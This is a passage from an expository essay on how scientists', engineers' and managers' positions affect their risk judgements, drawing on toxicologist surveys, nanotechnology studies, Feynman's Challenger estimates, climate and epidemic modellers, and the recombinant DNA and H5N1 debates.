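One question in the survey by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues bears on whether study makes people pessimistic. It asked how likely people would be to raise their estimate of the risk if new information suggested it was higher, and to lower it if new information suggested it was lower. All five groups said they were more willing to raise it than to lower it, though the difference was smallest among scientists. One scientist wrote that the difference was deliberate, because overestimating the risk would be a less serious mistake than underestimating it.

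If people really behave this way, someone who reads evenly balanced alarming and reassuring evidence will become more worried over time. That would be a learning effect, but it would not make anyone more accurate. However, these were people's predictions about themselves, and nobody checked whether they came true.

### Toxicologists in industry, government and universities

Toxicologists all study how substances cause harm, so they share more knowledge of hazards than physicists and biologists do. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked members of the US Society of Toxicology whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it does in animals. Only 22% of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with 49% of academics and 53% of government employees.

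In a shorter account of the survey of 170 toxicologists, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil also published as Kraus) reported that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues in animal tests generally, and less confident only when a test found cancer. We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, in which people trust a method until it gives an unwelcome result.

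Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and later to 312 British ones (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). Only about a third of the members of each society surveyed replied. The table shows the percentage who agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and the percentage who agreed that a chemical found to cause cancer in animals is reasonably sure to cause it in humans.

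| Country and employer | Animal reactions predict human ones | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, university | 72% | 58% | −13 |
| Canada, government | 68% | 56% | −12 |
| Canada, industry | 68% | 42% | −26 |
| Britain, university | 37% | 39% | +2 |
| Britain, government | 50% | 35% | −15 |
| Britain, industry | 52% | 30% | −22 |

Industry toxicologists had the largest drop in both countries, but government toxicologists, who had no products to defend, also became more doubtful when the result was cancer. One legitimate scientific reason for doubt is that animal cancer studies often use very high doses. Of the British toxicologists, 86% agreed that such studies overestimate the risk to humans because some of the cancers come from effects that happen only at those doses. Company toxicologists who test products may have more reason to think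 about this than academics do. In Britain, industry toxicologists did have more experience of testing, and academics had less experience of risk assessment.

The British survey also asked for ratings of 29 hazards, and academics gave the highest ratings to most of them. They were more than 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, workplace chemicals, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. An employer's interests might explain the ratings of drugs and workplace chemicals, but chemical and drug companies have no obvious stake in suntanning. Industry toxicologists seem to have been more relaxed about risk in general, perhaps because relaxed people are more likely to go into industry.

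Slovic and colleagues reported these differences between employers as simple percentages, without controls for sex, experience or type of work. Sex can't account for gaps this large, although women made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists, and gave higher ratings than men to 27 of the 29 hazards. If women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, the extra women at universities would add less than five points to the gap between academics and industry. Type of work is a more serious problem, and the researchers said that separating its effect from the employer's would require a study designed for that purpose.

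Researchers in Britain showed participants the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Toxicologists who had spent more years doing experiments tended to see stronger evidence, which runs against the idea that practice makes people optimistic. The correlation was only 0.19, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in their judgements.

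Only eight of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with an expert panel's verdict on all four studies. In Canada, toxicologists who saw strong evidence of cancer in the same data were more likely to be women and to think nuclear power a high risk to society, although neither their sex nor their view of nuclear power is relevant to tumours in rats. Slovic later argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

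### Scientists who develop nanomaterials and scientists who study their effects

By the early 2000s companies were putting nanomaterials into products such as tennis rackets and food containers, but researchers had done little work on their safety. In interviews published in 2007, Maria Powell compared two groups of scientists at a major American research university. The "upstream" scientists, such as chemists, physicists and engineers, were developing the materials, while the "downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, might later study their health effects.

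Most of the upstream scientists thought nanotechnologies posed no new or substantial risks, while most of the downstream scientists worried about new, unforeseen and possibly substantial risks. Upstream scientists were also less likely to think that other people's concerns were based on valid science, and they tended to consider a narrower range of uncertainties.

Much of the disagreement was about whether nanomaterials were "new". For example, manufacturers have put tiny silver particles into food containers to kill microbes. A chemist could reasonably see this as another use for a familiar metal, and a toxicologist could just as reasonably ask whether such small particles reach parts of the body that larger ones do not. Even if they accepted all the same facts about silver, they could disagree about whether its long history of use is reassuring.

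Powell's interviews suggested that the difference came from disciplinary background, the information each group came across and its contact with other fields. Type of employer can't explain the result, because everyone worked at the same university. The downstream scientists' concern also can't have come mainly from evidence that nanomaterials had hurt people, since little such evidence existed. They were probably applying what they knew about other harmful substances and asking what could go wrong, as people in their discipline habitually do.

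But the upstream scientists differed in involvement as well as training, because they were developing the materials and their careers may have depended on them. In a later ethnographic study, *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, upstream scientists spoke affectionately of their materials and played down the risks, while downstream scientists saw some of the same kinds of materials as potentially very dangerous. Both groups followed the same laboratory safety norms. *Great deeds or great risks* (Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues, 2016) found a similar split, in which upstream scientists saw opportunities while other scientists saw both opportunities and risks. To separate the effects of training and involvement, a study would need to include chemists with no stake in nanomaterials, or toxicologists who helped develop them.

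### Nanoscientists and the public

In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) found that people who work on nanotechnology worried less than the public about some of its risks but not others, whereas Powell's upstream scientists might lead us to expect them to worry less in general. They put identical questions to 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post and to 1,015 American adults by telephone. To find established scientists, they searched more than 90,000 publications and wrote to about 1,000 authors whose work other researchers had cited at least five times.

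Of the seven possible harms in the surveys, the public was more worried than scientists about five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. Scientists were more worried about pollution and new health problems. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20% of scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about pollution, and more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public about health. Sampling error could account for much of the small difference on pollution, but the difference on health is less likely to be due to chance.

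The scientists were also more optimistic about the benefits, such as better treatments for disease, so their concern about health didn't come from a general dislike of the technology. They saw a hazard despite their enthusiasm. Scheufele said they were pointing to missing research, not known problems: "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." Knowing which tests nobody has run is part of understanding a hazard. Most of the public had no way to learn which tests were missing, because news coverage paid little attention to health and environmental risks.

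This result is compatible with Powell's. Just over 30% of the nanoscientists were concerned about health, so most were not, and neither were most of Powell's upstream scientists. A sample of highly cited authors may also include some toxicologists who study nanomaterials. Scheufele and colleagues compared scientists as a whole with the public, so their averages can't show whether the developers were worried.

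### Learning about nanotechnology

In opinion polls, few Americans claimed to know much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as the public became better informed. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues, including Slovic, tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

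The experiment, which Kahan's research group describes on the Cultural Cognition Project website, had 1,850 participants. Some received balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and others received none. The researchers also measured participants' worldviews. Hierarchical individualists are comfortable with differences in rank and want people left to look after themselves, while egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective responsibility.

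The information did not make people more favourable overall. Compared with people who had not received it, hierarchical individualists who read it were more inclined to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians were more inclined to think the reverse. Most of this effect would not show up in an average across everyone.

These participants, who moved in opposite directions, must have weighed the risks and benefits differently or drawn different conclusions from the same facts. Different starting beliefs alone don't easily explain the opposite shifts.

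The experiment may also explain the polls. People with individualistic values were more likely to approve of nanotechnology and to have already learned about it, so Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) concluded in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that familiarity had not caused the approval. Kahan said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies first. This is a selection effect, as in Trammell's example, but here it makes learning about a technology appear to cause optimism.

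Unlike the surveys of scientists, this design can separate the effect of information from the choice to seek it out. It can't show what caused the worldviews, because the researchers measured them but didn't assign them. The participants were also members of the public who read a little material, and years of scientific training might make worldview matter less.

The Canadian toxicologists' answers give some reason to doubt that. For 36 of 38 hazards, they were less likely than the public to call the risk high. But the toxicologists who gave higher ratings were somewhat more likely to favour equality, to distrust people in authority and to oppose imposing small risks without consent. Slovic and colleagues compared how 26 such attitudes and opinions were related to risk ratings in the two groups and found very similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.84.

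## Missile guidance and the Space Shuttle: engineers and managers

University and industry toxicologists differ in what they work on as well as in who pays them. Engineers and managers on a single programme argue about the same machine, so it is easier to see whether their positions affect how much they trust it. Two American programmes, long-range nuclear missiles and the Space Shuttle, have left good evidence of who had doubts.

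### The certainty trough

The accuracy of intercontinental missiles mattered a great deal in the Cold War because a warhead that landed a few hundred metres off target might leave a buried Soviet silo intact. It was also hard to establish, because the United States test-fired its missiles across the Pacific and never along the polar routes they would take in a war. Any estimate of wartime accuracy was therefore an extrapolation.

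The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed designers of guidance systems and others involved in the missile programmes for his history *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he called it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and people ignorant of it fear it. He drew a curve to replace this common expectation.

The curve plots uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. The people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who test gyroscopes, are on the left. They are fairly uncertain because they know how much adjustment and judgement go into each figure. The curve then drops to its lowest point among people committed to the programme who only use the figures, such as managers and military planners. It rises again on the right and is highest among people hostile to the programme or committed to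 a rival technology.

MacKenzie's curve is a schematic summary of his interviews and several other pieces of research. He did not plot anyone's answers on a scale, and the axes have no units, so readers cannot use the curve to work out how much less certain an engineer was than a manager.

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, belongs at the right-hand end of the certainty trough. He favoured bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue, as a reading group recounted in a blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). The post objects that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political position. A planner who believed in missiles might have known no more about gyroscopes than Goldwater did and differed from him only in preferring missiles to bombers.

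Opponents also used doubts about missile accuracy for incompatible purposes. According to MacKenzie, quoted in a student essay on MIT OpenCourseWare, people cited the uncertainty to argue for bombers, for larger warheads, and for cancelling the MX missile and adopting a more dovish policy. Their low confidence is therefore weak evidence about how accurate the missiles were.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, summed up a similar idea as "distance lends enchantment," a phrase people have since applied to AI. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explained that the further people are from the real scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them, which means outsiders can be more certain than insiders.

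Collins and MacKenzie agree that insiders are less certain than either the programme's supporters, who believe it works, or its opponents, who believe it doesn't. They seem to differ about outsiders because MacKenzie put the greatest uncertainty furthest from the work. But his vertical axis shows uncertainty about the technology, so someone convinced that missiles would miss counts as highly uncertain on his curve and as very certain in Collins's sense.

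An engineer who doubts an official accuracy figure may think the true figure is better or worse, so doubt isn't always pessimism. But when the official figure is a failure rate close to zero, as NASA's was for the Shuttle, doubt leads to pessimism, because the true rate can't be much lower but could be far higher.

### Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

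Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, based his estimate on the failure record of earlier rockets. He had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Those flights included the first few of new designs, when engineers were still finding mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that careful inspection and choice of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. In a lecture about the investigation, Feynman (1987) said that Ullian had settled on about 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 per flight.

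Senior NASA officials told Ullian that the Shuttle was too safe to need the charges and put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The estimate did not come from a count of failures. A 1985 NASA safety document said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. It argued that the rocket record came from unmanned flights, and that for a vehicle with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that success was close to certain or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that the document cited NASA's history of success but declined to use history to estimate the failure rate.

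Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines, which burned liquid fuel, would cause a flight to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Relation to the engines | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer | Advised NASA on engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | Oversaw the engines for NASA | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | Made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
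| NASA management | Received the Marshall engineers' reports | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he expected at least one surprise for every 500 times an engine flew. Each Shuttle had three engines, which raised the risk, but some failures would affect only one of them and leave the crew able to abort. He concluded that unknown faults alone made it unreasonable to put the chance of a failed mission below 1 in 500. Known but unfixed faults would increase that chance.

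At a meeting at Marshall, Feynman asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. A manager named Lovingood said they didn't, and mentioned that he had trained as an engineer. Feynman then had everyone write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. He had the same kind of training as the others, so a lack of technical education doesn't explain the difference, although this is an anecdote about four people.

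The Rocketdyne engineers do not fit the simple contrast between engineers and managers. They were closest to the making of the engines, so MacKenzie's curve would lead us to expect doubt from them, but their estimate of the risk was about 30 times lower than the one from Marshall. They also worked for the company that sold the engines, while the outside consultant gave the highest estimate of any engineer in the table.

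NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, or about one every 68 flights. If the true risk of loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%; at 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

The engineers had an advantage over the managers who had set the official figure, because they spoke to Feynman after *Challenger* exploded. But Ullian apparently argued with senior officials before the accident, and the engineers' estimates also fit the record of later flights. NASA flew 110 more missions after *Challenger* and lost one, a rate very close to 1 in 100, even though it had redesigned the boosters.

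The flight record is a much weaker test of the estimates in the table. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but there was about a one in four chance of no such loss even if the consultant's estimate of 1 in 100 was right. The managers were badly wrong about the Shuttle as a whole, but Rocketdyne's figure for the engines may have been closer to the truth than Feynman thought.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In his lecture he combined the two explanations, arguing that NASA had to persuade Congress to fund a new project after the Moon landings, so it exaggerated how cheaply and how often the Shuttle could fly. He thought its leaders then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because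 they could make their case more honestly if they didn't know. He admitted that many people had explained to him why this theory was wrong, and that he couldn't remember their explanations.

If he was right, the managers had arranged things so that little bad news reached them. This differs a little from ordinary motivated reasoning, in which they would have received the bad news and judged it leniently.

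### How damaged seals came to seem acceptable

*Challenger* was lost because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its boosters. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, were meant to seal the joint. Before the first Shuttle flew, engineers found that pressure inside the rocket made the joint open slightly, so the rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second to fill the gap. On several flights gas burned into the rings or blew past them.

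The Shuttle's O-rings were not designed to erode at all. After gas ate a third of the way through one ring's radius on a flight, officials claimed "a safety factor of three", because in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry easily. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

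NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice as high as the formula predicted and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves into believing they understood the damage, and he compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette.

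The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the documents and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. Many people had believed that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

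Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. A Shuttle would come back with damage that the design did not allow for. The team would formally record it as a possible danger, study it, find reasons to think the joint would hold, and formally accept the risk. The next Shuttle would fly and return safely. When worse damage appeared, the team compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. Each step was small, and nobody noticed how far the standard had moved since the 1970s.

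Repairs added to this confidence. Engineers had used heat-resistant putty to give the seals extra protection, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work because the Shuttle kept coming back. The commission later found that NASA's own leak test was making holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings.

Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan as saying that the belief that the risk was acceptable dominated among "the managers and engineers working most closely" on the booster problem. These people had handled more burned seals than anyone else at NASA. They learned from experience, but 24 safe flights were too few to show whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

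Some engineers remained alarmed. Feynman mentioned letters containing the phrases "HELP!" and "This is a RED ALERT!", and on the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and *Challenger* flew at 29°F. The Thiokol engineers knew that cold rubber springs back slowly, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA. Their objection is compatible with Vaughan's account, because engineers who had come to accept damage on ordinary days could still oppose a launch in much colder weather, where they had no successful flights to reassure them.

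Feynman and Vaughan both thought that people had sincerely come to treat survival as evidence of safety, so they disagree less than the dispute over Feynman's Russian roulette comparison suggests. Feynman put most of the blame on managers, whereas Vaughan found the same belief among engineers.

The same thing happened to the engine standards. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA intended to use the engine. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Some later tests produced cracks by 1,150 seconds. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely and treated cracks as a maintenance problem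 instead of a safety problem.

NASA repeated the mistake with *Columbia*. Insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and hit the Shuttle on many earlier launches without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the damage as routine. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

### Attachment among people who build models

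MacKenzie's curve implies that the people who produce knowledge are the best judges of its flaws. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen disputed this in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). She had interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they deal with, and observed them at work. The modellers build general circulation models, computer programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans to project how greenhouse gases will change the climate.

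Lahsen found it hard to distinguish a model's producers from its users. Scientists in several places contribute to a model, so a person who writes the code for clouds may have to trust the code others wrote for oceans. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying their models' shortcomings.

Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes some of Lahsen's evidence. Meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and shut out ideas from outside. Modellers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data did not support their model. Lahsen thought the jokes might show that they recognised the tendency in themselves.

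The meteorologists were not neutral either, since they wanted a chance to check the models and felt shut out. Isaac Held, a climate modeller, replied in a comment on the post that most of his colleagues spend most of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. He added that some oversell their research and others are too critical of it.

Held also defended scientists who suspected the measurements when models and observations disagreed about warming high above the tropics. During El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, that part of the atmosphere warms about as much as the models and simple theory predict. The modellers therefore had a reason to doubt the data besides loyalty to their models, but a critic would have had trouble telling whether evidence or loyalty led them to doubt it.

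Other climate scientists describe themselves much as MacKenzie would expect. Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor in *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them," although she still relies on them.

Research on models of infectious disease helps to explain how both descriptions could be true, because a person can list many flaws in a model and still overrate it. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) drew on 24 interviews with scientists, policy-makers and advisers, along with documents about Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The modellers interviewed knew a great deal about their models' weaknesses and still believed that governments should act on the results.

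The modellers also worried about admitting those weaknesses. One told the researchers it was "very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start". How much doubt they expressed depended on the audience. A scientific paper claimed that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. The following year, one of the paper's authors helped write a government report which said that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use.

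Users who hear only the confident version will be more confident. David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that the epidemic had closely followed the models' prediction for a policy of rapid culling that included neighbouring farms. But later reconstructions showed that new infections had peaked between 19 and 21 March, before the new measures came in, so the policy can't have caused the initial decline. King was at the bottom of MacKenzie's trough, where uncertainty is lowest, and the modellers' reluctance to share their doubts may have contributed to his confidence.

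### Which positions went with doubt

On the Shuttle, the higher estimates of risk came from people who dealt with failures and did not have to win support for the programme. Ullian counted failed rockets, Marshall's engineers studied cracked blades, and the consultant had no engines to sell. The lowest estimates came from managers, who had to win money from Congress and keep to a launch schedule, and the next lowest came from engineers at the company that made the engines.

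Dealing with failures does not always keep people doubtful. The teams who worked on the seals saw plenty of damage, but they grew more confident as they stopped counting it as failure. A modeller who has explained away many mismatches with the data may grow more confident in the same way, though Held's example shows that the explanation is sometimes right.

Ullian's estimate also counts against Sjöberg's view that experts play down the risks they are responsible for managing, since he rated a risk he managed about a thousand times higher than his superiors did. However, he was responsible for the safety of people on the ground, not for the success of the Shuttle, and a high estimate supported his case for the explosive charges he wanted. Responsibility for preventing harm may push estimates in the opposite direction from responsibility for keeping a programme going.

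Managers and engineers sometimes agreed. Feynman found that they communicated well about the Shuttle's flight software, where neither had let the standards slip. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and programmers investigated the origin of every error it caught, of which there had been only about six. Even so, some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive.

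The best evidence that a person's role can matter by itself comes from the night before *Challenger* flew. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, at first supported his engineers' advice against launching. Then someone told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he changed his mind. His training and data were the same as earlier that evening, so neither a selection effect nor new knowledge of the seals explains the change. But nobody asked him for a probability before or after, so his estimate of the risk may not have changed along with his recommendation.

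## Gene splicing and laboratory-altered viruses: researchers judging their own work

Robert Lund changed his advice within an evening and without new data. The biologists who first spliced genes changed their minds more slowly, while new data were arriving, so their reasons are harder to identify.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. They usually put it into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the added genes as it multiplied. Some of them warned publicly that the technique might be dangerous and asked their colleagues to stop. Within a few years, many in the field thought the danger was very small.

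### The scientists' own warnings

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned him to object that this bacterium lives in the human gut. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and then postponed that step. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was not a neutral historian.

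At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer revealed that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The committee included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

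About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that recombinant DNA work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. Berg (1995) acknowledged that they had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgement. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that matched precautions to the presumed hazard of each experiment. A speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quoted NIH's admission in the guidelines that "the hazards may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

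### Gene splicers and specialists in disease

Most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar knew far more about DNA than about epidemics. Fredrickson writes that many in the field had only rudimentary training in handling microbes that cause disease. Ephraim Anderson, a medically trained British scientist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection, asked the panel on plasmids for a show of hands from those who had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. The panel members sheepishly admitted that they had probably all had too little. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12, a strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories worldwide, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

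Anderson knew more about the hazards than the panel did and was less worried, just as the risk experts in Oregon had been less worried about nuclear power. But Stanley Falkow, who also had a medical background and an encyclopaedic knowledge of bacteria, was among the more cautious participants.

Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH who studied hybrids of SV40 and another virus, was more cautious still. He wrote a minority report asking for stricter conditions on experiments with animal viruses than the rest of his panel wanted. At a meeting in January 1973, though, experts had reviewed the viruses then in use and found no case of one causing cancer in people, and Lewis recalled feeling less concerned about that danger afterwards.

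### Whose alarm faded

Watson changed his mind early. At the January 1973 meeting, he had rejected a colleague's suggestion that progress against cancer might justify five or ten deaths. At Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start. Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter to the Academy, immediately asked what had changed in six months. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

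The later safety tests can't explain a change that came before them. Watson may have been more consistent than he appeared, because in 1973 he was talking about tumour viruses, not gene splicing. He also directed Cold Spring Harbor, whose scientists wanted to do this kind of research.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama more plausibly changed his mind because of what he learned. A month after Berg's committee published its request, he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions, and he stopped some of his own experiments. He then led the effort to breed a version of K-12 too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into K-12 posed essentially no danger to the public, and that he had reached this conclusion reluctantly because it went against his earlier feelings. His conclusion covered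 ordinary K-12 too, which made the weakened version he had helped develop less necessary.

Some insiders stayed worried. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, was among the biologists who signed an open letter to the Asilomar meeting. The signers wanted the moratorium to continue and did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the technique wisely on their own.

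### Evidence and pressure

The most persuasive evidence was about the bacterium. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding genes to K-12 was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic strain. To cause an epidemic, a microbe has to colonise people, make them ill and spread between them, and K-12 had lost much of its ability even to live in the gut. Many of the specialists did not splice genes themselves, so they had less to gain from a reassuring answer. But according to Fredrickson, the plasmid panel at Asilomar had already made similar calculations, and the debate had moved too fast for people to absorb them.

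Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. In a related experiment, they put the polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this virus did infect some mice when it carried two joined copies of the DNA, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Critics argued that the work had found a new route of infection, but most biologists thought it reassuring. The team published these results in early 1979, shortly after NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Colleagues may have heard the findings earlier, but the findings can't explain Curtiss's letter or the conclusions at Falmouth.

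The absence of accidents was weak evidence by then, because researchers had been working under the new restrictions for less than four years.

Scientists also wanted to avoid regulation. By 1977 members of Congress had drafted bills to control the research, several towns had held hearings, and opponents had gone to court. Distillations describes Berg as so consumed by the controversy that he hardly had time for his own work. At Asilomar in 1975, however, the wish to stay in charge had favoured stricter rules. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that courts could hold them liable for injuries and that government would insist on being involved. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree on their own restrictions. Showing that they took the hazards seriously could protect their independence then, but by 1977 they could protect it by showing that the hazards were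 small.

### Learning or interests

The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, compared American and British policy on genetic engineering from 1972 to 1982. She described interest groups competing for control of the technology, with gene patents and the future of research at stake as well as public safety. Her title comes from a 1976 meeting of specialists in Bethesda, Maryland. One participant said a strong argument about epidemics would make much of the public's concern go away, and called this molecular politics rather than molecular biology. Wright argued that officials then used the scientists' answer about epidemics to relax precautions against other hazards, such as illness among laboratory workers.

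In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky paid particular attention to who had defined the problem. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents, which molecular biologists could hope to prevent by technical means, and left out deliberate misuse such as biological weapons.

Researchers could also profit from gene splicing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) finds that one early gene-transfer experiment both increased fears about safety and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Cohen voted against the Asilomar statement, but he said he objected because he had not seen its final wording.

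Curtiss's letter and the Falmouth meeting are hard to explain by self-interest alone. Wright's account better explains why officials applied a conclusion about epidemics so widely. When Fredrickson wrote, about 15 years after Asilomar, none of the hazards debated there had appeared, which suggests that the people who became less worried were right about most of this research. It doesn't show why they changed their minds, since people can reach a correct conclusion because it suits them. The record is also a poor test of the experiments they had feared most, because restrictions prevented many of them.

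### Two estimates for altered flu viruses

A similar dispute began in 2011, after two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other. About 60% of people with confirmed natural H5N1 infections had died. The researchers wanted to find out whether such a virus could start a pandemic and which natural strains to watch.

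In January 2012 they and their colleagues, 39 people in all, agreed to pause this work for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause and then ended it themselves a year after it began. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments while it assessed the risks.

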